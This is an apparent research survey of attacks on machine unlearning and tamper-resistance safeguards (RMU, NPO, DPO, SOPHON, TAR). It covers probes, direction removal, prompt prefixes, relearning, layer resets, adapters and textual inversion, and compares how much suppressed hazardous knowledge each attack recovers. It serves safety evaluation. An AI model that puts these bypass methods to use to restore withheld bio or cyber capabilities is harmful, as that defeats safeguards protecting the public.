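Li and colleagues found that the method works by making the feature vectors longer. Steering them towards a random direction worked as well as steering them towards one meant to represent a novice's knowledge, as an earlier version had done. In a larger model, Yi-34B, the length of the vectors on hazardous text rose sharply after about 200 training steps, while on harmless text it stayed close to its original value.

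In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared the features of successive tokens and found that the disturbance acts almost like a switch. In one question, the features at layer 7 were normal until "vir", the first piece of the word "virulence". From there on, nearly all the tokens had features pointing in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Vocabulary triggers the disturbance, regardless of the question's intent. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the model began with sensible advice about washing hands, then made spelling mistakes, and ended in repeated fragments.

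A toy example shows how this affects a readout. Suppose early layers identify the country a question is about and represent France as (1, 0, 0) and Italy as (0, 1, 0). A later layer rescales its input to length 1, then adds "Paris" if the first number exceeds ½ and "Rome" if the second does. Unlearning changes the early layers so that every geography question gets an extra 10 in the third position. France becomes (1, 0, 10), which the later layer rescales to about (0.1, 0, 0.995). For either country, neither of the first two numbers exceeds ½, so the later layer adds nothing.

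A probe for capitals, tested on countries that were not in its training questions, now fails at every layer. The features before the lookup step identify the country but not its capital, and the features after it also lack the capital because the lookup never happened. Yet the table of capitals is intact in the weights, and setting the third number back to zero restores every answer.

By the same reasoning, readouts from Zephyr-7B after RMU should do badly at every layer, even if layers 8 to 31 still store all the facts. Below layer 5, the features are identical to the original model's, so a readout scores the same as before unlearning. That score is low because the logit lens starts to pick out correct answers only at layer 19 in the original model. By layer 19 in the RMU model, the features have already passed through the disturbed layers.

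### What the readouts recovered

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell by only one point. To check whether the model still contained the knowledge, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. They did this at every layer and on models of different sizes. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, and they concluded that RMU does more than superficially mask the information.

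The toy model shows why this does not follow. Another, simpler problem is that Li and colleagues describe training probes only on unlearned models. Half of the biology set is about 636 questions, far fewer than the 16,388 parameters of a probe on Zephyr-7B, so the probe might generalize badly even on the original model. Without a probe trained on the original model for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the failure is due to RMU.

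Łucki and colleagues did run the comparison, using the logit lens on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li's team had released. They also trained two other versions. One used NPO (negative preference optimization), which lowers the probability of unwanted answers relative to the original model. The other used DPO (direct preference optimization), a common form of safety training, to make the model prefer a refusal to the correct answer. All three versions scored between 27.9% and 29.9% on the biology questions, compared with 64.4% for the original.

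The original model scored 66.2% when read through the lens at its best layer, so the lens works. The RMU model scored 31.8%, the NPO model 38.6% and the DPO model 48.2% (the paper's text gives 56% for DPO). The DPO model apparently still computes many answers in its middle layers and suppresses them later. The lens recovers 20.3 of the 36.5 points the DPO model lost in training, compared with 9.1 of 34.9 for NPO and 1.9 of 34.5 for RMU.

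Differences of two or three points mean little here, because each figure is the highest score across all layers, which chance can inflate, and the lens prompts included an extra instruction to answer with a letter. On the cybersecurity questions, the NPO model scored 29.6% at its best layer but 32.7% at its ordinary output. With identical prompts, the best-layer score should be at least as high as the ordinary score, because the lens at the last layer is the ordinary output. The cybersecurity results are also harder to interpret because the original model scored only 42.6%.

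### Taking the disturbance out again

If RMU works like the toy model, removing the disturbance should restore the answers without any retraining. Łucki and colleagues tested this without changing any weights. As the model ran, they removed the direction in which unlearning had shifted the features at each layer. The RMU model's accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original's 64.4%. Editing the features at only the three layers that RMU had changed fully restored accuracy, and editing them at layer 7 alone gave 56.7%.

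Reteaching cannot explain this result. The edit removes the same direction for every question, so it carries no information about which answer is correct for a particular one. The facts must come from the weights, most of which RMU did not change. The result also shows that the disturbance does not completely overwrite the features. If it had replaced them with one fixed vector, removing that vector would have left no features for the later layers to use.

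This ranks the three methods very differently from the lens, by which RMU is the most thorough and DPO the least. With the directions removed, the RMU model recovers fully, while the DPO model reaches 50.7% and the NPO model 45.1%. RMU makes one concentrated change early in the network, so the answers don't appear in any later readout, but the change is easy to undo. NPO and DPO spread their changes out, and editing any single layer of those models gave at most about 38%. NPO was more resistant than the other methods, but it lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

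The attack was strongest with access to the original model, which shows what normal features look like, but Łucki and colleagues still got 54.6% from RMU using only the unlearned model. They also got past the disturbance by changing only the prompt. They searched for text that would prevent the disturbance when placed before any question, and raised RMU's score to 53.9%. Li and colleagues had tried a related search on an RMU version of Yi-34B and got only gibberish after 2,500 steps. The later search succeeded because its designers had adapted it to RMU, so the earlier failure was little evidence of what the model still contained.

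### Newer methods, and a model from which prompts recover nothing

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) provides the sharpest contrast between attacks with and without retraining. The researchers made Yi-6B, an open-weight model, unlearn research abstracts and code in 100 successive requests. They used gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on the material to be unlearned (the forget set). Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.90% to 0.00%.

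They then tried rephrased prompts, a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safeguards), and five examples from the forget set placed before the question. They also tried storing the weights at lower precision, which alters them slightly without training. None of the four methods brought accuracy above 0.03%. Fine-tuning on the forget set brought it back to 78.21%.

This model had lost far more than the forget set, so the 0.03% is weak evidence of successful deletion that only reteaching could reverse. In a run with a slightly lower learning rate, which should do less damage, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. That model scored 19.6% on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday reasoning, which is about what guessing would give. If a model can no longer answer questions about anything, no prompt can get correct answers about a particular topic from it. RMU's models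 still work normally on other subjects.

Fine-tuning on other data supports this explanation. An equal amount of retain-set text, containing none of the forget set, brought accuracy on the forget set back to 75.86%, and unrelated text brought it to 65.66%. Much of the recovery must therefore come from repairing the model's general abilities. The recovery does not prove that the model had kept the forget-set documents, since a model that is good at abstracts and code will also do fairly well on examples it has never seen.

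Xu and colleagues also tested RMU and three methods published in 2025: UnDIAL, AltPO and PDU. At the middle of three learning rates, the four methods cut accuracy on the forget set to between 14.7% and 27.4%, and relearning brought it back to between 72.1% and 79.1%. At the highest rate, relearning brought forget-set accuracy back to only 41.2% to 61.3%, but unlearning had also reduced accuracy on the retain set to 18.4% or less.

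Only one combination, which restricts gradient ascent to the most influential weights, resisted recovery while leaving the model mostly usable. Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%, while retain-set accuracy stayed above 50%. However, the attacks on this version used no forget-set data, and in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

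These results concern ordinary text rather than WMDP questions, and recovery was measured mainly by retraining. Xu and colleagues compared the features themselves using similarity measures such as CKA. After a single unlearning request, CKA stayed close to 1 at every layer, so the features had hardly changed even though accuracy on the forget set had dropped. A readout would probably succeed on such a model, but similarity alone does not establish that.

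### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

Updating the weights recovers much more than reading the features does, but it brings back the problem of reteaching. Deeb and Roger designed their test with held-out facts to solve it. They start from a definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

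I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the texts the model trained on would have been different, and so would its weights. After perfect unlearning, nothing in the weights would give any hint as to which year was correct.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so the test estimates it through an attack. Retraining on four fifths of the unlearned facts can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts. After that, any accuracy above guessing on the remaining fifth, which is independent of the rest, has to come from the weights. A probe tests whether the features contain an answer when the question is asked, while retraining can also reveal facts that the weights store but the disrupted model fails to retrieve.

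They ran it on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods and four sets of facts: dates of events, MMLU questions, invented birthdays, and WMDP questions. They first removed WMDP questions that relied on the same facts as other questions or that tested skills. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method could not pass by blocking one way of phrasing a fact.

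The reported figure of at least 88% for knowledge from pretraining is a ratio of two accuracies, not the share of facts that survived. If the original model scores 80% after retraining and the unlearned one scores 70.4%, the ratio is 88%. But a model with no knowledge would score 25% by guessing, which is already a ratio of 31%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives (70.4 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25), or 83%, which is still most of the knowledge.

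The same test also recovered most of the lost accuracy from the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the accuracy on held-out dates.

To check that the test can find hidden facts, they built a model that was certain to contain them. They taught it invented birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers frozen, until it got 98% right. Then they froze the first half, where the model had learned the birthdays, and unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. The retraining attack quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%, far above the 31.2% limit for a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. The test therefore clearly separates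 hidden knowledge from absent knowledge, at least for facts of this kind.

### The results side by side

Scores in the first five rows are for WMDP, and in those from Łucki and colleagues for its biology questions only.

| Test | Unlearning method and model | What the attacker trains | Score on the unlearned model | Score on the original model | Model that never had the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
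| Linear probes, Li and colleagues | RMU, models of different sizes | A four-way readout at each layer | Slightly above 25% | None described | Not run |
| Logit lens, Łucki and colleagues | RMU, Zephyr-7B | Nothing | 31.8% | 66.2% | Not run |
| Logit lens, Łucki and colleagues | NPO and DPO, Zephyr-7B | Nothing | 38.6% and 48.2% | 66.2% | Not run |
| Direction removal, Łucki and colleagues | RMU, Zephyr-7B | Nothing; edits features | 64.7% | 64.4% (no edit) | Not run |
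| Direction removal, Łucki and colleagues | NPO and DPO, Zephyr-7B | Nothing; edits features | 45.1% and 50.7% | 64.4% (no edit) | Not run |
| Held-out facts, Deeb and Roger | Three methods, Llama 3 8B | The model's weights | At least 88% of the original's score | Same retraining | Run for invented birthdays: 31.2% |
| Prompts and lower precision, Xu and colleagues | Gradient ascent, Yi-6B | Nothing | 0.00–0.03% | 78.90% (no attack) | Not run |
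| Relearning, Xu and colleagues | Gradient ascent, Yi-6B | The model's weights | 78.21% | 78.90% (no attack) | Not run |

The nearly empty last column matters most when interpreting the middling scores. The 45.1% recovered from the NPO model is no better than the score from always choosing the longest option, so it could reflect recovered test-taking shortcuts rather than biology knowledge. The DPO model's scores are only a little higher. RMU's 64.7% is far too high for that shortcut to explain.

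### From choosing an answer to writing one

Most of these scores count correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The logit lens, as used here, and a four-way probe each produce only an answer letter, and Deeb and Roger's retrained models also only had to choose among options. Li and colleagues warn that WMDP does not test whether a model would give someone the information in a helpful and timely way. They add that a model can score as well by memorizing phrases as by understanding the material.

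RMU gives a specific reason to expect a gap between multiple-choice accuracy and the quality of written explanations. An explanation takes hundreds of tokens rather than the one needed for a multiple-choice answer, and the model has to process each token before writing the next. Łucki and colleagues suggest that every dangerous term in the reply adds to the disturbance, which would explain why replies start well and then degenerate. Even when the model was given the first part of a correct answer, its continuation still degenerated. An attack may therefore suppress the disturbance long enough to get the right letter but not a paragraph.

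They measured this gap with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. They took 24 pieces of text that each restored the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy to some degree, had the model write 50 tokens after each question, and used the original model to compute the perplexity of the writing. Up to about 40% accuracy, higher accuracy went with more fluent writing. Above that, the relationship no longer held, and the texts that restored the most accuracy did not produce the most fluent replies. Some produced replies that were coherent but wrong, and the researchers describe many of the model's conversational answers as incorrect and overconfident.

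In a second comparison, Łucki and colleagues had the original model answer the biology questions in its own words, then measured how predictable those same answers were under the RMU model. The RMU model's perplexity was about 1,600 times the original's. When they inserted stray characters into the questions to avoid triggering RMU, the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy came within 2.2 points of the original's. Its perplexity also fell sharply but was still about 16 times the original's, which means it gave each token of a normal answer, on average, about a sixteenth of the probability that the original gave it.

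Part of that factor does not reflect knowledge. The original model wrote the answers, so they were bound to have low perplexity under that model, and the stray characters may have changed the style of text to which the RMU model assigned high probability. Perplexity also measures how likely a text is, not whether it is true. In a direct test, experts would grade written answers from the original, unlearned and attacked models without knowing which model wrote each one.

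Retraining can restore a model's ability to write out solutions, at least in mathematics. Xu and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn a set of mathematics problems, then measured its score on GSM8K, a test of school word problems that usually take several steps. In one run with gradient ascent, its score fell from 80.1% to 0.0%, then rose to 83.2% after fine-tuning on the unlearned problems. On a harder mathematics test, its score recovered to only 5.1%, compared with 9.0% originally.

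## Resetting layers and training them again

Relearning adjusts the unlearned model's weights. An attacker can also reset some layers to random weights first, then train either the whole model or only those layers, with the rest frozen. Resetting a layer removes the safeguard's changes along with the useful things the layer had learned, which the attacker then has to restore by training on their own data.

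Reset layers have far more parameters than a linear probe, so training them could more easily teach the capability anew. The capability's return is therefore weaker evidence that the backbone had kept it.

### When a fresh start helps

Consider a model with only two weights, f(x) = a·b·x. The early layer b computes a feature and the later layer a uses it. The capability is to output x itself, which requires ab = 1. If the loss is L = ½(ab − 1)², measured at x = 1, the gradients are

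∂L/∂a = (ab − 1)·b

∂L/∂b = (ab − 1)·a

A defender can suppress the capability by setting either weight to zero, or both.

| Released weights | Fine-tune both | Reset a, train only a | Reset a, train both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 1 | Works | Works | Works |
| a = 1, b = 0 | Works | Fails | Works |
| a = 0, b = 0 | Stuck | Fails | Works |

With a = 0 and b = 1, the safeguard is in the later layer and the early feature is intact. Every attack works, and a reset works no better than fine-tuning. With b = 0, the defence has destroyed the early feature. If b stays frozen, the output is zero for any value of a.

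When the two layers' weights, a and b, are both zero, their gradients are also zero, so ordinary fine-tuning never changes them. Resetting a to 0.5 gives b a gradient of −0.5, and training both layers then succeeds. However, the feature is gone, so the model has to relearn it from the attacker's data.

Real networks rarely have gradients of exactly zero, but a defence can place the weights where gradients are tiny or lead to a poor solution. Resetting layers should help most against such a defence, or against a safeguard confined to layers the attacker can do without.

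### Which layers a network can afford to lose

Resetting some layers can lower a network's accuracy even after retraining, and even when the network has no safeguard. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, trained an eight-layer image classifier on 500 ImageNet classes. They froze the first few layers, reset the rest and trained those again on the same photographs. The data and task were unchanged, so any loss of accuracy came from splitting the network.

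When Yosinski and colleagues kept only the first one or two layers and reset the rest, the network returned to its original accuracy of 62.5%. It did worse when they kept three, four or five layers, especially four or five. When they reset only the last one or two, accuracy recovered almost fully. They suggest that neighbouring layers in the middle had adjusted to one another during the original training, and that the upper layers could not relearn that arrangement alone. Training all the layers after the reset eliminated the drop in accuracy.

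Language models can recover from resets more easily in one respect, because each block adds its result to a running vector and later training can teach the model to ignore a reset block. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues used this property in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) to study BERT, an early language model that researchers mostly fine-tuned to classify text. They reset every layer above a chosen one in the 12-layer version, then fine-tuned the whole model on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

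How much a reset hurt performance depended heavily on the amount of training data. With tens of thousands of examples, most of the benefit of pretraining came from the early layers, probably because training could build substitutes for the later ones. With 500 examples, the pretrained later layers generally mattered more. Keeping the first six layers' weights and resetting the rest still gave large gains after fine-tuning, even though linear probes on those six layers scored near chance. As with RMU, the weights could be useful even when a readout failed.

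Resetting layers can even improve performance. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reset between one and six of the top blocks of the 24-block BERT, choosing the number on validation data. On 1,000 examples of a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the reset raised accuracy after three passes through the data from 52.2% to 66.4%. With longer training, accuracy was 67.5% without the reset and 68.8% with it, so the reset mainly saved time. Resetting too many blocks cancelled the benefit. They suggest that the top blocks were overspecialized for the pretraining task.

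BERT had no safeguard to remove. If a defended model relearns faster after a reset, that alone does not show that the safeguard was in the reset layers. The attack needs the same reset on the undefended model as a control.

### Watermarks that survive a reset

Researchers also used resets to try to remove watermarks, hidden behaviours that let a developer prove ownership of a model. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to give randomly chosen labels to 100 abstract pictures. They compared four attacks: fine-tuning the last layer, fine-tuning all layers, resetting the last layer and training only that, and resetting the last layer and training all layers. They called the fourth attack "re-train all layers", although it resets only the last one.

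The watermark survived all four attacks largely intact when the network had learned it from the start of training, but the fourth attack removed much of it when it had been added to a finished network, especially on CIFAR-100. Most safeguards for open-weight models are also added late. If they behave like late watermarks, a reset followed by full training should weaken them more than it weakens what the model learned in pretraining, but this is an inference from small image classifiers.

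In another test, Adi and colleagues gave a watermarked CIFAR-10 model a new last layer and trained the whole network for 20 passes over a different set of photographs. When they put the old last layer back, the model still gave 72% of the abstract pictures their secret labels, compared with 7% for a model without a watermark, so the earlier layers had kept most of the behaviour.

A watermark that seems lost may also come back. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) restored watermarks lost in fine-tuning by reintroducing ordinary training data, without the secret pictures, as long as the weights had not changed much.

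### SOPHON

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, designed a defence with resets in mind. Their aim was that fine-tuning a protected model on a restricted task should cost at least as much as training a new model from scratch. SOPHON looks for weights θ that minimize

−E[loss on the restricted task after fine-tuning θ] + μ·E[loss of θ on the original task]

where μ sets the balance between the two goals. Nobody can compute the first term exactly, so SOPHON simulates fine-tuning for 50 steps and adds up the losses along the way. Some simulations start from the whole model, and others start from the model with its final layer reset.

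Maximizing the usual classification loss is unstable because its gradient stays large as the model gets worse. One replacement that Deng and colleagues use for classifiers is to minimize −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The gradient of this loss shrinks to zero as p does, so training stabilizes once the model is reliably wrong.

Researchers trained a classifier on ten ImageNet classes, protected it against learning CIFAR-10, and attacked it in three ways, two of which reset the final layer. After 20 passes through the data, a network trained from scratch reached 62.7% accuracy.

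| Attack | Unprotected model | SOPHON model |
|---|---|---|
| Train everything, no reset | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| Reset the final layer, train everything | 85.1% | 13.3% |
| Reset the final layer, train only that layer | 44.5% | 10.4% |

Guessing scores 10%, so the defence held against all three attacks. Accuracy on the original task fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%. The last attack was weak, since it does worse than training from scratch even on the unprotected model. The defence's training had also included resetting the final layer, and nobody tested resetting deeper layers.

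The protection depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The results so far come from a momentum optimizer. When Deng and colleagues used Adam and Adadelta instead and trained for another 30 passes, accuracy reached 75.6% and 78.8%. They report that this was 10 to 13 points above training from scratch but took about ten times the effort. SOPHON still met its stated goal of making fine-tuning require much more effort, but an attacker willing to train that long got a better model. With a third optimizer, Adagrad, accuracy varied widely between runs, averaging 49.8% with a standard deviation of 32 points.

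### Later tests of SOPHON and similar defences

*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) tested SOPHON and four related methods that keep a classifier accurate on one set of images and make it fail on another. The tests used CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two separate collections of photos showing similar kinds of object. The attacker had a tenth of the training data and could make up to 50 passes over it. The table gives accuracy on the images the defence was meant to block.

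| Defence | Before attack | Train everything, no reset | Reset last layer, train everything | Reset last layer, train only that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 17.6% | 37.8% | 9.6% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 8.8% | 15.9% | 9.7% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 53.3% | 10.4% | 9.7% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 72.9% | 68.5% | 16.8% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 58.4% | 53.1% | 12.1% |

SOPHON did badly here. Both attacks that trained the whole network raised accuracy above the 65.7% that an undefended model gets on these images without fine-tuning. The protection had also reduced accuracy on the permitted images from 88.2% to 69.5%, a much larger drop than in the original tests. But the two image sets have the same classes, so the network's ability to classify the permitted images helps it classify the blocked ones. Hong and colleagues also give no result for training from scratch on the same small dataset,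 the comparison SOPHON's designers set for themselves.

The reset itself had no consistent effect. It more than doubled the recovery from NTL, but it made a successful attack on H-NTL fail. In the H-NTL run, accuracy on the permitted images also fell from 87.2% to 19.0%. At first, a random last layer sends almost random gradients to the layers below, and these may have ruined the features before the new layer had learned anything. The results have no error ranges, so luck is hard to rule out.

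The last column fits the two-weight example better. Training a new last layer on frozen features left accuracy at 17% or lower for every defence, as we would expect if the defences had damaged the features the attacker needed.

A gentler change to the starting weights than resetting layers can be enough to weaken a defence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested defences meant to stop an image generator from learning an artist's style. They multiplied some of the attention weights by ten and divided others by ten, which left the model's outputs exactly the same, and then fine-tuned it. For one artist, a defence called CLAMP had made the imitations 30.5% less similar to the originals than an undefended model's, but after the rescaling the difference was 7.0%. Protection fell for both defences and all five artists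 in that test. Since the rescaling erased nothing, much of the protection must have depended on the particular weights from which fine-tuning started.

### Retraining the last layers to unlearn

Developers can also reset layers to remove knowledge. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) proposed EU-k, which freezes the early layers, resets the last k and retrains them on the retain set. A variant that needs less compute, CF-k, skips the reset and continues training the last k layers, so that they gradually lose the knowledge. *Machine unlearning through fine-grained model parameters perturbation* (2024) later used both as baselines, with k set to 5 and 10.

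EU-k appears to work well when judged by accuracy on the removed class. Goel and colleagues used it to remove one class from a five-class classifier that had recognized 97.3% of new photographs of that class. The classifier recognized 4.3% of them after EU-1, which resets only the last layer, and none after EU-10. However, EU-10 took 10.8 seconds, only slightly less than the 12.3 seconds needed to retrain the whole network.

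This test is too easy, because a new last layer trained without the removed class won't learn to predict it, whatever the features contain. Goel and colleagues designed a harder one, the interclass confusion test. They swapped the labels on some of the photographs of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and trained a 110-layer network on the altered data. The mislabelled photographs were the forget set. A network retrained without them should rarely confuse the two classes, so any extra confusion after unlearning must come from the forget set.

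EU-1 failed this test because the network still confused the two classes, on both new photographs and the mislabelled ones, even though its last layer had learned only from correct labels. The bad labels had changed the features in earlier layers. Confusion fell steadily as Goel and colleagues retrained the last 10 and then the last 50 layers, so the forget set had affected layers far back in the network. How far back depended on the original training, and when that training used early stopping and a technique that mixes images together, retraining 10 layers removed nearly as much confusion as retraining 50 layers did without those techniques.

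A developer who resets only the last few layers can therefore leave much of the unwanted knowledge in place. An attacker who does the same may miss traces that a safeguard trained into the whole network left in earlier layers.

### What a reset would cost in a large language model

Resetting the last four blocks of a 32-block language model discards an eighth of its block parameters, or nearly 0.9 billion weights in Zephyr-7B.

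The discarded blocks helped to produce every kind of text, so the attacker has to restore the model's general ability as well as the suppressed capability. A few thousand examples on a hazardous topic would teach the new blocks little else, and 0.9 billion fresh weights could memorize them. General text may therefore account for most of the training data and most of the compute. This text is easy to obtain, so compute would be the main obstacle. Each further block the attacker resets brings the attack closer to training from scratch, which the usual threat model excludes. A model that only has to choose among four answers might need much less training than one that has to write explanations.

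These are inferences from the model's size and from the BERT experiments, which tested classification rather than writing. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much text a 32-layer model needs after such a reset.

There also seems to be no published test of layer resetting on a tamper-resistant language model, such as those Tamirisa and colleagues trained with TAR. One likely reason is that simpler attacks already work. Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences against relearning on Llama-3.1-8B, and all ten failed under ordinary fine-tuning once the attacker tried different learning rates. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a newer defence on Llama-2-7B against a range of learning rates and training lengths, and concluded that it slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

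Of the methods in these tests, pruning is the most similar to a reset. It removes selected weights without replacing them. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that pruning, like fine-tuning, can substantially restore knowledge in unlearned language models, often to nearly the original accuracy. But pruning is much more selective than wiping a whole block, so its success is weak evidence of what a reset would achieve.

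The safeguard's location would matter as much as the cost. RMU changes only layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, so resetting the last four blocks would leave all of its changes in place. TAR's protection comes from simulated attacks that start from the released weights, but an attacker who resets layers would start from different weights. That could weaken the defence, though if TAR has also altered the early layers, the attacker would have to train those as well.

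## Adapters and learned inputs added to a defended model

Adding an adapter erases nothing, which avoids the main drawback of a reset. The model keeps its general abilities, and the attacker only has to restore the suppressed one. Adapters are also a common way to customize open-weight models on modest hardware, so there are already free tools for training them. A learned input usually requires training even fewer parameters, because the attacker freezes every weight and trains only a few vectors that go into the model alongside the text.

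### How LoRA works

With LoRA's two thin matrices written as B and A, a frozen weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, then A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16. The attacker trains 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. A reduces the layer's input to 16 numbers, and B turns those into a correction to the layer's output. Training normally starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as released. After training, the attacker can add BA to W and get an ordinary model of the original size.

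Full fine-tuning can reach every model that an adapter can, since W + BA is just one possible value of W. An adapter may still succeed where full fine-tuning fails, because the two take different routes from the same starting point. Let G be the gradient of the loss L with respect to W, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One step of plain gradient descent changes W by −ηG. The adapter's gradients are

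∂L/∂B = GAᵀ and ∂L/∂A = BᵀG

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. B starts at zero, so A's gradient is zero too and the first step changes only B. The resulting change in W is −ηGAᵀA. This is the full fine-tuning step filtered through the few random directions in A.

This example uses a layer with one output and two weights, where G = (−3, −1). An adapter saves no parameters on a layer this small, but the arithmetic is the same as for a larger one. The last column shows how much the loss falls for a small step.

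| Method | Change in the two weights | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | (3η, η) | 10η |
| Adapter starting with A = (0.8, 0.6) | (2.4η, 1.8η) | 9η |
| Adapter starting with A = (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.6η, −0.8η) | η |

The second adapter lowers a weight that full fine-tuning would raise. A defence that makes training fail only along the paths full fine-tuning takes may therefore not stop an adapter. The two adapters differ only in their random start, yet one makes nine times as much progress. With 16 random directions instead of one, the random start should matter less. Full fine-tuning and adapters also take steps of different sizes, so using the same learning rate for both does not make a comparison fair.

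### Learned inputs

A language model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, before its first layer. An attacker can directly train a set of new vectors, called a soft prompt, and place them in front of a question. These vectors need not match the embedding of any real token, so they can have effects that no typed prompt can. In a model whose embeddings have 4,096 features, a soft prompt of ten vectors has 40,960 parameters.

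Image generators give a simple example. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the embeddings of a text prompt. To train it, developers add noise ε to a picture and minimize

E‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖²

where z_t is the noisy picture, t the noise level, c the encoded prompt and ε_θ the model's guess at the noise. Suppose a developer has used concept erasure, the equivalent of unlearning for image generators, to stop the model from drawing parachutes. Textual inversion, the best-known learned-input method, could bring them back as follows:

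1. Collect a few photographs of parachutes.
2. Add an invented word to the model's vocabulary, with its own embedding v.
3. Add noise to the photographs, and have the model predict the noise from a prompt containing the new word.
4. Adjust v to reduce the error, keeping all the weights frozen.
5. Use the invented word in new prompts.

A small linear model shows when this can work. In this model, a 2 by 3 matrix W turns an embedding into two features, and the remaining layers draw a parachute when the features are (1, 0). The word "parachute" has the embedding (1, 0, 0).

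| Version of the model | Rows of W | Features for "parachute" | Can a learned input give (1, 0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Word disconnected | (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) | Yes, with v = (0, 0, 1) |
| Feature removed | (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) | No |

In the second version, gradient descent on v finds (0, 0, 1), even though no real word has that embedding. In the third, the first feature is zero for any input, but a rank-1 adapter can restore it by adding (1, 0, 0) back to the first row. A learned input can elicit only what the frozen weights can still produce, because unlike an adapter, it can't add new connections.

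People normally use textual inversion to teach a generator something new, such as the look of their own dog, so success does not prove that the model had retained the concept of a parachute. In language models, an attacker who trained a separate soft prompt for each question could push the model towards the known answer. To prevent this, Che and colleagues trained each learned input to work across all questions, so that it could not carry the answer to any particular one.

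### TAR and the attacks it simulated

Adapters became an issue for tamper resistance with TAR, the defence that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. TAR starts from an ordinary safeguard, which pushes the model's features on hazardous text towards random vectors. It then minimizes

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, L_TR measures how far the attack has succeeded, L_retain protects performance on harmless text, and the two λ values set the balance.

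The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's loss, it rose sharply in the first few steps of a simulated attack and then fell again. They got better results by maximizing entropy, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens even after an attack. The loss then stayed high throughout the simulated attacks and throughout a real attack more than ten times as long. TAR did not block learning in general. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised a protected model's accuracy on economics questions from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its score on WMDP's biology questions stayed at 24.0%.

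In TAR's training, every simulated attack on hazardous knowledge updated all of the model's weights. In their first red-teaming tests, in 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 28 attacks on the biology safeguard. The average score afterwards was 31.3%, compared with 70.5% for an undefended model. Two of the attacks used LoRA, and the researchers reported that TAR was not robust to either.

They expected that adding such attacks to the simulation would fix this, as it had before. An earlier version of TAR was vulnerable to an attack that trained on harmless text and then on hazardous text, which brought the score to 63.9%. After they added that attack to the simulation, it brought the score to only 24.7%. However, this kind of fix requires the developer to know about an attack before releasing the model.

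The team later repeated the tests with new runs, again simulating only attacks that updated every weight. The table gives WMDP scores after attacks on TAR models. The matched attacks used the same data, optimizer and learning rates as the two adapter attacks.

| Attack | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, matched to the adapter attacks | 25% and 25% | 25% and 23% | 28% and 25% |
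| Adapters | 68% and 62% | 38% and 32% | 36% and 34% |
| Strongest full fine-tuning attack | 61% | 38% | 36% |
| Undefended model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |

In biology, full fine-tuning failed completely in the matched comparison, while the better adapter recovered 43 of the 45.5 points between guessing and the undefended score. But two other full fine-tuning attacks, with learning rates outside the range simulated during TAR training, reached 60% and 61%. The defence was therefore also weak against attacks other than adapters that the simulations had not covered. In chemistry and cybersecurity, the adapters recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, as did the strongest full fine-tuning attack.

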